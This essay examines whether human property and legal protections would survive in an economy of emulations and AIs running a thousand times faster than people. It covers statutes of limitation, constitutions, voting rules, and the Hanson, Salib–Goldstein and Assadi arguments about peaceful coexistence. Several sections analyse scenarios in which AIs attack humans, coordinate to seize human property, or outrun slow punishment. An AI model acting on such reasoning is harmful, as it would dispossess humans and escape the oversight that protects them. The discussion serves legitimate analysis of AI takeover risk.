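| The firm's answer is due | 66 | 181 years |
| The court gives judgment | 365 | 1,000 years |

The evidence may survive well. Paper and computer disks age in calendar time, so the lease and the bank records are physically only a year old. The bigger danger is deliberate deletion. A firm that routinely destroys records after seven subjective years would delete them within 62 hours, more than a week before the owner noticed anything. She should keep her own copies of everything the case depends on.

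The em who decided not to pay would probably retire within five weeks of the breach, and about ten em careers would fit into the year before judgment. If that em retired soon after the breach and then ran at human speed, it would remember the decision about as well as a human witness would. The firm might also have stored a copy of the em from the day of the breach, which could testify with a fresh memory. But the firm would control the copy and could erase it before a judge ordered the firm to keep it.

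The firm's money is much less likely to remain. One figure cited in debates about long-lived funds is that 99% of businesses end within a century. If the same rate applied per subjective year, the firm would have an even chance of closing within five and a half days of the breach, and it would almost certainly be gone by the time of the judgment. The owner would still have her warehouse, which cannot be moved, but American bankruptcy law lets a trustee recover only some of the payments that a failed company made to favoured creditors, usually those from the last 90 days before the bankruptcy filing.

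Even a firm that survived and lost the case could profit from the delay. New York courts generally add 9% a year to the sum owed in a commercial contract case, so an owner who was owed $100,000 would receive $109,000 after a year. If the economy doubled every month and the firm had invested her money at the average return, it would have about $410 million by then. To compensate her fully, the court would have to award interest at the economy's rate of growth.

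The Quebec arbitration shows how long such a case can take now. Gleiss Lutz reports that the clinic's claim concerned services from 2019 to 2022. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the arbitrator issued his award on 8 August 2025 and the court annulled it on 22 April 2026. The parties then had 60 days to choose another arbitrator to decide the case again. The 257 days between award and annulment would be 704 subjective years for a kilo-em.

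If deadlines ran in subjective time and the court were fast, the warehouse case could go from notice to judgment in about ten hours. The firm would still exist, the same em might be in charge, and the $100,000 might still be in its account. This would be better for the owner than the human court if she had a fast lawyer who acted at once. But she first notices the missing payment on the tenth day, and the six-year limit for contract claims would have run out after 2.2 days, so she couldn't sue.

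### Serkin's theory that property slows change

Christopher Serkin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, offers a principle for choosing which party's clock to use. His *What Property Does* (2022) argues that property law protects people's reliance on resources by moderating the pace of change. People come to rely on things through purchases and gifts, but also through habit. Someone who farms a field for fifteen years comes to depend on it, while an owner who ignores it for that long gradually stops depending on it. On this view, adverse possession transfers title when the occupier's reliance exceeds the owner's.

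River boundaries are a clearer example. If a river between two farms shifts fifty feet over many years, the legal boundary normally moves with it, but if a flood shifts the river that far overnight, the boundary stays where it was. English judges traditionally counted a change as gradual only if it was imperceptible. In an 1884 case that Serkin recounts, Lord Coleridge asked how long an observer was supposed to watch the water.

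In a fast economy, whether a legal change seems gradual would also depend on how fast the observer thinks. Serkin discusses two nearly identical Pennsylvania laws that made mining companies leave some coal in the ground to support the buildings above. The Supreme Court struck down the first in 1922 and upheld the second in 1987. Serkin attributes the difference to the intervening 65 years, during which mine owners had got used to regulation. For a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, 65 years pass in 24 calendar days. A kilo-em judge could sincerely regard a new restriction on human landowners as the result of slow, settled change, although the owners had known about it for less than a month.

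Adverse possession is harder still. An em that has worked in a warehouse for ten subjective years may have come to rely on it as much as a human farmer relies on a field. But the human owner has been away for less than four days, and her reliance hasn't declined. Among humans, the occupier's reliance grew over the same years in which the owner's faded, so courts rarely had to decide which of the two mattered more.

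Serkin's principle favours the human if courts require the owner's reliance to have faded, but the em if a strong enough attachment by the occupier will do. He describes the doctrine as weighing the owner's reliance against the occupier's attachment, which could support either result. The principle does rule out simply converting every deadline into subjective time, since that would take property from people who had no chance to adjust.

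Serkin's account may also describe judges better than governments. He draws mostly on American court decisions and accepts that new laws sometimes change property abruptly. Courts did little to slow the dissolution of the English monasteries or the land seizures of the twentieth century.

One of his cases suggests an alternative to a fixed number of years. The village of Valatie in New York banned mobile homes outside designated parks but let existing ones stay until their ownership changed. When an owner died about twenty years later, his daughter objected that the rule gave some families more time than others. New York's highest court upheld the rule. For human owners at least, a period that lasts for the owner's lifetime adjusts to the owner's speed.

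### Lives in being plus 21 years

The rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a dead person can control property, has measured time in lifetimes for centuries. If a gift depends on an uncertain future event, it must be certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the gift was made (a "life in being").

Suppose a woman leaves her house to her son for life and then to his first descendant to become a doctor. That might not happen for two hundred years, so under the traditional rule the gift to the doctor is void from the start. The gift would be valid if she required the descendant to qualify within 21 years of her son's death. A trust measured by the life of a newborn baby can last about a century, and Wellington Burt's will used nearly all of that period.

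Serkin sees the rule as a rough compromise between a donor's wishes and the interests of the people who later live with the property. Most American states have since weakened or abandoned it. Harding attributes this mainly to changes in tax law in *Perpetual Property* (2009). In 1986 Congress taxed gifts that skip a generation but exempted a limited amount, and a family could use that exemption to benefit many generations by leaving the money in one very long trust. States then competed for this trust business. By most counts, more than half of them now allow perpetual trusts or trusts lasting several centuries. Florida limits new trusts to 1,000 years. If a court counted in a kilo-em's time, that limit would end a trust after one calendar year.

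Where the old rule still applies, how long a trust could last would depend on whose life a court accepted as the measure. If it were a human with fifty years to live, the trust could last those fifty years plus 21, or 71 calendar years, which is 71,000 years for the kilo-ems who run it. If it were a working em with a subjective century to live, and the added 21 years were also subjective, the trust could last only 44 calendar days. An em running at one ten-billionth of human speed takes 27 million calendar years to live through a day, so a trust measured by its life would be practically perpetual.

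In a 1932 case about a gift for the care of a man's dogs, an Irish judge ruled that the measuring lives must be those of human beings, not of animals or trees in California. Courts would have to decide whether an emulation counts as a human being, and when it dies if copies of it survive. A donor could avoid these questions by naming living humans as the measuring lives.

A human owner might welcome a perpetual trust, but its instructions could quickly become obsolete. An Iowa law cancels many old restrictions on land use unless somebody renews them within 21 years. If those years were counted in the AIs' subjective time, the owner would have less than eight days to renew. American courts can also cancel a restriction on land when conditions have changed so much that it no longer serves its purpose, and after a thousand subjective years of building, a neighbour would have many changes to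 cite.

### Contracts that have to last for centuries

Even a very detailed contract between an owner and her manager or tenant would avoid these problems only if it covered events that nobody has yet imagined. If there is a 1% chance each year of an important event that the contract doesn't cover, a ten-year lease has about a 90% chance of avoiding any such event. Over a thousand subjective years, the chance is about one in 23,000, and the parties should expect around ten such events.

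Better drafting would help. *AI and the law* (2024) argues that AI will reduce the need for courts by helping lawyers write more complete contracts, but will also increase that need by making lawsuits cheaper. If AI cut the chance of a gap from 1% to 0.01% per subjective year, a contract would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand subjective years without one. But a fifty-year human retirement contains 50,000 subjective years, and the contract would have less than a 1% chance of lasting that long without a gap.

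A charity founder's instructions can soon go out of date. Adam (2026), in *Foundations can outlive their charitable missions*, describes the boarding school for orphans that the chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife founded in 1909. Orphanages began to fall out of favour in the 1920s, less than twenty years later. At k = 1,000, that interval would last less than a week of human time. The school has since widened its admissions. By 2024, its fund had grown to more than $23 billion, with an annual surplus of over $850 million that it can't easily spend.

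A court can change the purposes of such a fund under a doctrine called cy pres, but it has to stay as close as possible to what the donor intended. The results are hard to predict. Adam notes that the Hershey fund got permission to spend $50 million on a medical school in 1963, but not to spend $25 million on a training centre for teachers in 1999. Private contracts usually depend on renegotiation instead, so both parties have to be available to agree on new terms.

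The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that owning something largely means having the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A human landlord would formally keep that right. But if her AI tenant needs permission to rewire the building and she takes a day to reply, the tenant waits 2.7 subjective years.

The delay could strengthen the landlord's bargaining position. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and the more impatient one gets less. If offers follow each other quickly, each person's share is proportional to the other's impatience. An em that disliked waiting a subjective year as much as the landlord dislikes waiting a calendar year would be a thousand times as impatient as she is, so she would get about 99.9% of the gain. If both cared only about the interest they lost by waiting,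 they would split the gain equally.

She has this advantage only while the tenant needs her particular building. A tenant with other choices would rent from a faster landlord, or from a human who had agreed in advance to let a fast agent answer for her. If human landlords had to compete for tenants, many would probably do this, and the agents would then decide nearly everything the lease left open.

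## Votes, statutes and constitutions under rapid turnover

An owner who wins every lawsuit can still lose her property if the law changes. A legislature can amend a statute or introduce a tax, a country can change who votes, judges can reinterpret an old clause, or a new constitution can replace the old one. The table gives a case of each and shows how long people took to notice the change and get it altered.

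| Change | Case | When people noticed | Time taken to alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended statute | New Zealand's 2004 act giving the foreshore to the Crown despite Māori claims | Before it passed | 6 years |
| New tax | Britain's poll tax, which reached England in April 1990 | By the first bills | 1 year until the government gave it up, 3 until it ended |
| Changed franchise | Mississippi's 1890 constitution, which took the vote from nearly all Black citizens | At once | 75 years |
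| Reinterpretation | The US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling that a city could take homes for private development | Within days | About 2 years in most states |
| New constitution | Chile's 1980 constitution, written under military rule | At once | 9 years until the first major amendments |

Even the quickest of these responses, the defeat of the poll tax, took a year, which would be a thousand subjective years at k = 1,000. These changes were also famous, whereas voters might not notice a new definition in a tax code for years. Mississippi took longest because the people who had lost the vote couldn't use it to win it back. Reversing a rule also may not return the property, as the state laws passed after 2005 didn't give the homeowners in that case their land back.

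### How long constitutions last

A national constitution is usually harder to change than a statute, but Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that only half last more than nineteen years. At k = 1,000, nineteen subjective years take about a week.

An earlier version of the study, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), covers 792 constitutions of independent states between 1789 and 2006. Governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and about 19% could expect to last fifty years, which is 18 calendar days at k = 1,000. The study counts a constitution as ended if a government suspends it or replaces it without following that constitution's amendment rules. South Korea has completely rewritten its constitution several times through formal amendments, so this method overstates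 how stable its constitution was.

The risk also changes with age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* puts the peak at about age fifteen, when 2.7% of constitutions fail each year, and the rate at age fifty at 2%. (Both figures look low, since about 3.7% would have to fail each year for half to be gone in nineteen years.)

Constitutions' lifespans vary greatly by region. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, found averages of 43 years in Western Europe and North America, 52 in Oceania and 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. He counted living constitutions at their present age, so these averages aren't directly comparable with the nineteen-year figure. He also found that countries in these regions have mostly written new constitutions less often since 1945. The 2007 study found shorter lifespans worldwide after the First World War, but Jones left out Africa,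 Asia and Eastern Europe. The rich countries of Western Europe and North America have not replaced their constitutions often, which suggests that economic growth by itself doesn't shorten constitutions' lifespans.

Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, describe three features associated with long-lived constitutions. Inclusion means that many groups helped to write or approve the constitution, specificity means that it settles matters in detail, and flexibility means that people can amend or reinterpret it easily. In the 2007 study, a constitution that was easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for a rigid one. The American constitution has lasted despite scoring poorly on all three features, and Elkins and colleagues compare it in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* to a Frenchwoman who smoked until she was 117 and died at 122.

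Amendments may keep a constitution in force without helping a property owner, because they can change the clause that protects her. Norway has made 316 amendments to its constitution since 1814. India's constitution, in force since 1950, originally made property a fundamental right, but Parliament narrowed that right in 1951 and removed it from the list of fundamental rights in 1978.

Property can also outlast a constitution. France has had about ten constitutions since 1804, but its civil code still defines ownership in its 1804 wording. If constitutions fail at 3.7% a year and endowments at about 0.25%, then at most about one constitutional change in fifteen destroys a given endowment, even if such changes cause all the losses. A kilo-em society that replaced constitutions at the same rate in subjective time would go through about 36 in a calendar year. With a one-in-fifteen risk each time,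 a human property claim would have about an 8% chance of surviving them all.

### Humans alone vote

If only humans can vote and hold office, human owners can together block any new tax, statute or amendment. The old law and their property titles then stay in force by default. But the economy would soon outgrow that law. If it doubled just once a year, it would grow 16-fold during a four-year term. Fast clerks, contractors and arbitrators would have to settle whatever the statutes didn't cover.

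Elkins and colleagues expect rigid constitutions to do badly when society changes quickly, because people who can't amend the rules have more reason to break them. America's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, let any of the thirteen states veto an amendment, and Rhode Island used its veto in 1782 to stop a federal import tax. The convention of 1787 ignored the unanimity rule and declared that nine states could start a new government. Rhode Island's veto had lasted about eight years, which would be about three calendar days at k = 1,000.

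Human voters might also lose control of their own leaders. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, warns that automating the executive branch without strengthening the checks on it would shift power to the people in charge. If a president's AI officials ran at k = 1,000, each would work for 4,000 subjective years between presidential elections.

### All minds vote in calendar-time elections

If every mind had one vote, ems could soon outnumber humans. If there were a million ems on election day and their number doubled every month, they would pass eight billion, roughly the number of humans, in thirteen months. By the next election, humans could not block any measure under simple majority rule unless enough ems, perhaps including slow retirees, sided with them.

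Other ways of counting votes give very different results. In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion of democracy among ems, one commenter suggested that a person who makes a copy should have to split their vote with it. Under that rule, billions of humans would easily outvote the ems in Hanson's scenario, most of which are copies of a few hundred people. Another commenter asked whether an em that runs ten times as fast as a human should have ten times the vote, since it would experience a four-year term as forty years. Someone replied that this would roughly amount to giving the rich more power if ems could buy speed. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly and that weighting votes by speed is feasible, though it requires intrusive monitoring. With speed weighting at k = 1,000, each em would have as many votes as a thousand humans.

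If elections are held every four years, a kilo-em waits 4,000 subjective years between them, or about forty careers. The effect on owners depends on how fast the legislators work. Human-speed legislators can do little more in four years than a legislature does now, but kilo-em legislators can spend thousands of subjective years rewriting property law before any voter can remove them.

Fast voters would probably demand shorter terms. In *Reimagining Democracy*, Schneier (2025) asks whether ten-day terms might suit some offices even among humans, and describes a system that lets people transfer their votes to another representative at any time. Even a ten-day term would last 27 subjective years for a kilo-em, but humans would struggle to follow such frequent campaigns.

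Norway's constitution has an amendment rule that would help voters who act slowly. A member of parliament has to propose an amendment before a general election, and two-thirds of the parliament has to approve it after that election. As long as elections follow the calendar, humans have time to learn about the proposal and campaign against it, but they still need enough votes to stop it.

### Fast minds legislate among themselves

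If fast minds make the laws without human voters, a human owner can't formally block them. She can petition, use whatever legal rights she still has, or try to move her property elsewhere. By default, each new law binds her whether or not she has heard of it.

A four-year term in a kilo-em's subjective time lasts 35 hours of human time. According to HeinOnline's *Tracking Constitutional Change Around the World* (2026), Brazil reached the 138th amendment to its 1988 constitution in 2025. Kilo-em legislators working at the same subjective pace would pass about ten amendments per human day. Nepal's interim constitution of 2007, quoted on Hypothesis, gave an assembly two years to write a permanent constitution. At k = 1,000, that deadline would be less than 18 hours away, though Nepal didn't finish until 2015.

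Native Americans had little say in the laws that governed their land. In 1887, when many of them were not citizens and could not vote, Congress began to divide tribal land into individual plots and open much of the rest to settlers. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres that year to 48 million in 1934, or about 2.2% a year. Those 47 years would take 17 calendar days at k = 1,000. However, settlers wanted that particular land, whereas fast minds might not want what humans own.

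### When the people who made the bargain leave

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. He proposed that every constitution should expire after nineteen years because, according to actuarial tables, half the adults alive when it began would be dead by then. James Madison replied that most property rights depend on law, so they would expire too unless renewed, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

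In a fast economy, the people who made a permanent agreement with humans would soon leave office. With em careers of about five weeks at k = 1,000, half of those who had agreed to respect human property would retire within 18 days if their ages were evenly spread. An official who served for eight subjective years would leave in three days. Their successors would not have made the promise themselves and would know the reasons for it only from records. They might keep the agreement because it was law, or they might see no reason to keep it.

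Software minds could avoid much of this turnover. An em who negotiated the agreement could slow down or leave a stored copy to explain it later. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford archive copies at least every five subjective minutes, so a government could even keep replacing an official with copies saved on the day of the agreement. He also expects all the copies of one person to form a clan, which Slate Star Codex quotes him as calling a natural unit of "political representation". A clan could stay in politics, with much the same personality, long after its early members retired. An AI model could likewise keep the same values across millions of copies.

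These methods could make institutions more stable than human ones, but they could also preserve a bad ruler or an outdated policy. An official restored from an old copy would know nothing about politics since the copy was made. If a clan changed its mind, or a developer retrained an AI model, many officials could turn against the bargain at the same time.

In the 2007 study, constitutions were more likely to fail after a change of leader, which supports the worry about successors. But Elkins and colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, but he replaced it in 1937 and stayed in office. Leaders who never age would remove the risk from successors, but might increase the risk that a leader overturns the constitution to gain power.

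### Clauses that are meant to be permanent

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. The most common threshold for amending a constitution is a two-thirds vote, which lets any group with more than a third of the votes block a change. That threshold would protect humans only briefly if ems could multiply and each had one vote. If the two groups started out equal and the number of ems doubled every month, humans would fall to a third of voters after one month. Raising the threshold to three-quarters would let humans block changes for less than three weeks longer. A separate human chamber with a veto would protect humans however many ems there were, but only while others respected the veto.

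Myanmar's army had a secure veto of this kind. The country's 2008 constitution gives the army a quarter of the seats in parliament and requires more than three-quarters of parliament to approve an amendment. The veto was hard to take away because the army also controlled the weapons. The army blocked reforms in 2015 and 2020, then seized power in 2021.

Some constitutional clauses forbid amendment, and their record is mixed. Under the American constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and that rule has held since 1789. Bolivia's 1828 constitution banned all amendments until 1838, but the country replaced it in 1831. Tunisia's 2014 constitution included several unamendable provisions, but President Kais Saied replaced the whole document in 2022. In 1982, Honduras banned presidents from seeking re-election and barred the legislature from amending that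 rule, but its supreme court set the rule aside in 2015.

Dorf on Law's *Constitutions and Restaurants* (2010) argues that the possibility of such a reversal makes a constitution less reliable, even if the reversal never comes. Some governments now try to protect the judges as well as the clauses. International IDEA's *Annual Review Constitution Building 2024* describes reforms in Germany and Norway meant to fix weak points before anyone exploits them. Germany moved basic rules about its constitutional court into the constitution, so changing them now takes a two-thirds vote. A detailed clause also leaves judges less room for reinterpretation, though it may go out of date sooner. Versteeg and Zackin find that many constitutions combine detail with easy amendment instead of entrenching broad principles. A human owner could rely on such a constitution only if she had a say in the amendments.

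A treaty adds another party that can object. In 1868 the United States promised the Sioux a reservation that included the Black Hills, and agreed that the Sioux could give up land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877 with the signatures of about a tenth of the men. The promise lasted nine years, or a little over three calendar days at k = 1,000. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million to the Sioux, who have refused the money because they want the land.

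## Why fast agents might respect the property of slow ones

A treaty or a veto protects human owners only while the fast agents that could violate it prefer to respect it. They might prefer to because they need the same law, because trading with humans pays better than robbing them, or because each of them fears losing its own property next. These arguments mostly address agents that are more capable than humans, and they are less certain to hold for agents that are also a thousand times faster.

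### One law for everybody

In "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that humans living among vastly more capable robots could prosper for a long time if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. He compared these humans to a person choosing a country to retire to, who looks for people she likes, low prices and protection from theft, and cares much less about what the locals believe. He thought most of his students were mistaken to want robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill, and that experts worried too much about giving robots the right values.

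Hanson told Caplan that ems would have a motive for keeping property law because they would depend on it too. In his book, he adds that an attack on human owners might fail. Ems who slow down to retire would share humans' interest in keeping the law, because they too would live on old investments in a much faster world.

There could be many of these retirees, since an em's career takes only about five weeks at k = 1,000. If the number of ems doubled every month and all of them retired instead of shutting down, about 43% of ems would be retired at any time, and the rest would expect to join them within weeks. But a retiree at human speed costs a thousandth as much to run as a working em, so retirees might make up little of the economy. The working ems could also protect only their retired colleagues.

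Hanson's condition that everyone uses one law may be hard to meet. Fast parties have good reasons to settle their disputes in private courts, and the more business they move there, the less they lose if the public courts stop enforcing human titles. Humans would be safer if fast firms kept their most valuable property in the same registries that humans use. One commenter on the post added that a shared law has to stop any group from centralising power, since a group that controls everything no longer needs the law.

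### How much a slow reprisal weighs

Attacking owners is risky only if somebody can punish the attacker. Suppose human courts or armies can punish a theft thirty days later. For a kilo-em, the punishment is 82 subjective years away, and people usually give less weight to losses that far in the future. Economists describe this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a loss of $103 next year weighs the same as a loss of $100 now.

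For an agent at k = 1,000, the table shows the weight of a delayed fixed penalty as a share of its weight if it were immediate.

| Delay before the penalty | 3% per subjective year | Market rate, economy doubling monthly | Market rate, economy doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 92% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 week | 57% | 85% | 99% |
| 30 days | 9% | 50% | 94% |
| 1 year | practically zero | 0.02% | 50% |

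The 3% rate measures impatience per subjective year, while the market rate is the return on investment, which depends on how quickly factories and power stations can multiply in calendar time. In an economy that doubles every month, $50 invested today covers a $100 fine in thirty days, however long the wait feels. For a kilo-em, those thirty days last 82 subjective years, so the doubling is a return of only about 0.85% per subjective year. Kilo-ems with a 3% rate would therefore want to borrow and spend.

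A firm or a clan of ems that expects to exist in a month should discount a future fine at the market interest rate. An individual em is more likely to use its own discount rate, particularly for a penalty it can't save up for, such as deletion. To deter the em from stealing $100, a guaranteed punishment thirty days later would have to be as bad for it as losing more than $1,100, compared with $200 for the firm. The em may also have retired by then and left the problem to its successors.

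Courts can remove the market discount by making penalties grow with the economy. If a court takes half of a thief's fortune after a month in which that fortune doubled, the penalty is equivalent to losing half of it today. Penalties that grow this way don't offset personal impatience, which has to be met with a faster response, and only other fast agents or automatic systems could respond within hours.

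### Trade instead of conflict

The argument from trade has the most explicit mathematics. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts with a world where AIs have no legal rights, and humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or retraining an AI whose goals differ from theirs.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
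| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack would not help, because the winner of a war would control the courts.

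Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make small contracts that courts can enforce. Without enforcement, a sale is a small version of the same dilemma. An honest deal gives each party 3, but a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. If the injured party can sue, cheating brings only 2, so both perform. An attack still brings 5,000, but it also ends all future trade. Each side earns more than 5,000 from 1,667 honest deals at 3 each, so over that many deals peace is worth more than an attack.

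Mutual attack remains a possible outcome in this repeated game, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, as evidence that they mean to cooperate. They also cite research on trade and peace, though only among humans, who all live at the same speed. In one randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

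The figure of 1,667 deals leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more deals, but that is true only if the agent is patient. An endless series of payments of 3 is worth 3/r today, where r is the discount rate per deal, and this exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. An agent that discounts at 3% per subjective year would therefore need at least fifty deals per subjective year. At k = 1,000, that is one deal every ten or eleven minutes of calendar time, day and night.

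If the humans could manage only one deal a day, the endless series of deals would be worth about 36 to that agent. Discounted at the market rate in an economy that doubles monthly, it would be worth about 128. If the gains from each deal grew with the economy, growth would cancel the market discount and 1,667 deals would again be enough, but they would take four and a half calendar years, or nearly 4,600 subjective ones. These payoffs are only illustrations. In practice, the result depends on how much an attacker could seize compared with what it gains from each deal. In Hanson's scenario, the humans begin with almost everything an attacker could seize, and their labour is not worth buying.

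A lease can bring in rent every minute without the landlord doing anything, so slow humans could take part in frequent trade. However, the tenant would gain more by owning the building. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources keeps the peace only until the resources have been traded. After that, humans need to have labor to sell.

Salib and Goldstein think humans might still have something to offer AIs, even if AIs become better at every job. An AI that is short of computer chips could pay humans to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. This arrangement fails if energy is the scarce resource, because humans use energy too, and Binder found energy to be the biggest constraint on a fast economy. Speed also makes human workers less attractive. A kilo-em runs a thousand times faster than a human, so it would experience an hour's repair as a six-week wait.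 If humans have nothing left to offer, Salib and Goldstein write, "Private law rights will generate no human safety."

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi's argument doesn't depend on humans working. He asks why the other 49 American states don't take everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for each American outside Alaska. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing.

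Assadi calls secure property a focal point in a coordination game. In a coordination game, each player's best choice depends on what the others choose, and a focal point is the choice that everyone expects everyone else to make. An agent that honours existing titles does well as long as the others honour them too. If enough agents stop, nobody can rely on owning anything until the agents settle on a new rule. The agents don't have to like humans or trade with them for this to work. He doesn't think it depends on instinct either, since hunter-gatherers expected good hunters to share their kills and sometimes murdered those who refused.

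In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan objected that agents could settle on a different but equally clear rule, under which only those who produce something keep their property. Working AIs would then have no reason to fear losing theirs. Assadi replied that such a rule would be bad for "anyone who's planning to retire at some point", because there will probably be many kinds of AI, and the weakest of them will one day be as useless as humans while still owning what they have saved.

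Filan wondered whether AIs could avoid obsolescence through upgrades. Assadi answered that humans might get upgrades too, and that even a perfect engineer can lose work when fashions change. They also discussed a top class of AIs that does 60% of the work and has nothing to fear. Assadi thought this class would still lose something by robbing humans, because the AIs doing the other 40% might then refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the top AIs could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. The weaker AIs could threaten to wreck those computers first, but neither was sure how easy that would be.

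People's treatment of animals suggests that the fear of setting a bad example is a fairly weak motive. Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they expect minds more powerful than their own. Assadi replied on AXRP that pigs don't respect anyone's rights, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might judge them. The second point hardly applies to people who work on AI risk.

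One of Assadi's historical examples also supports Filan. In the 1830s the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land. Assadi considers this irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American offers. But white landowners did not conclude that they would be next, and Georgia gave the Cherokees' land to settlers by lottery. The Americans had taken the Cherokees' land without making their own property less secure.

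### A precedent that has to last for many generations

Rapid obsolescence should make agents more afraid of a bad precedent, because their retirement is closer and they discount it less. At a 3% discount rate, an em with fifty subjective years of work ahead gives its retirement a weight of about 23%, while an AI that expects to be obsolete in ten subjective years gives its retirement a weight of 74%.

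But shorter working lives also mean more generations, and each one has to keep the norm. At k = 1,000, a calendar year contains 20 generations of fifty years or 100 generations of ten. If each generation had a 1% chance of breaking the norm, the norm would have an 82% chance of lasting the year with 20 generations and a 37% chance with 100. The extra fear would have to cut the risk per generation to a fifth just to make up for the extra generations, and nobody knows whether it would.

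The norm also works only if every generation expects a successor. If AIs knew that progress was about to stop, the last generation would have no successor to fear and so no reason to respect the property of slower agents. The generation before it would expect to lose its property however it behaved, so it would have no reason to respect others' property either, and the same reasoning applies to earlier generations. Salib and Goldstein note that their cooperative outcome likewise requires that nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. Assadi thinks the limits of progress are far away, but a limit that is a thousand subjective years of research away for AIs might arrive next year for a human owner.

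A single violation could start a chain reaction, because once one AI had taken human property, the others would have less reason to refrain. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of taking some. With a hundred independent AIs, there is a 39% chance that at least one would do it. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but thought that AIs might police one another to protect the system. That would help a good deal, because fast police can act within a subjective week or two, too soon for the thief to discount the penalty. Human owners would then depend on the police continuing to count them as part of the system.

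### War Communism and Tasmania

Assadi's main evidence that attacks on property ruin economies comes from Russia. Under War Communism, between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized grain from peasants and banned private trade. Lenin reportedly predicted that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within six months. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output instead fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people.

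The economic historian Alec Nove gives similar figures. In 1921 large factories produced about a fifth as much as in 1913, industry as a whole a little under a third, and farms about 60%. But those eight years included the First World War and a civil war that cut off much of the country's coal and oil. Historians still disagree about how much of the collapse the policy caused and how far the policy was an emergency response to war.

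The Soviet recovery after War Communism is a worse sign for passive owners. In 1921 Lenin allowed private trade again and replaced the grain seizures with a tax, and by the later 1920s output was roughly back to its pre-war level. Most of the old landlords and factory owners never got their property back. The government had learned to leave working peasants and traders something to gain, and it could do that without compensating the former owners. Japan's economy also grew very fast after its land reform, which had paid landlords very little. Fast agents who knew this history might conclude that they could safely take property from passive owners if they protected everyone else's, especially since the three years of War Communism would last only about 26 hours of human time at k = 1,000.

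Assadi regards nineteenth-century Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking all of a people's property benefited the takers. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier. In Assadi's account, the Tasmanians lost most of their technology and had no authorities the British could negotiate with. Settlers killed many of them in a brief war, and the government moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. He thinks AIs would be less likely to treat humans this way if both had grown up under the same system of property.

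The Tasmanians did negotiate, however. Between 1830 and 1834 George Augustus Robinson, working for the colonial government, travelled around the island and persuaded most of the remaining people to leave. In 1846 some of the exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had made an agreement with Robinson and the governor and had kept their side of it. The historian Henry Reynolds takes that claim seriously. Of roughly 200 people sent to Flinders Island, 47 were left in 1847, and disease had killed most of the others. Aboriginal Tasmanians did not die out, and many people today descend from women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands. If there was an agreement, Tasmania is a worse precedent than Assadi suggests, because the stronger side made a bargain and ignored it once it had the land.

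He also gives examples of restraint, including the Indian princes who kept their lands under British rule. Another comes from the Mongol conquest of northern China, where an adviser named Yelü Chucai is said to have talked the conquerors out of killing the population and turning the country into pasture. Yelü argued that living Chinese would pay taxes. That is a reason to spare people who work, but humans in a fast economy might not work.

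### Agents that no longer need the norm

Property rights are useful to agents that can't fully trust each other. If AIs could coordinate perfectly, they could divide up human property without fearing what their partners would do next. Assadi doubts that they could coordinate this well. Even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have to hide what they know or can't bind their future selves. AIs could show each other their code, but neural networks are hard even for their owners to interpret. They could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one side might hide a back door in it.

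Partial improvements could still weaken the norm. Assadi told AXRP that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person a thousand times to see whether they would defraud him. Agents that can do this have less need to judge each other by how they treat humans. Kilo-ems would also have decades of subjective time in a calendar month to agree on which owners to exclude, and the owners might not hear about it until the end.

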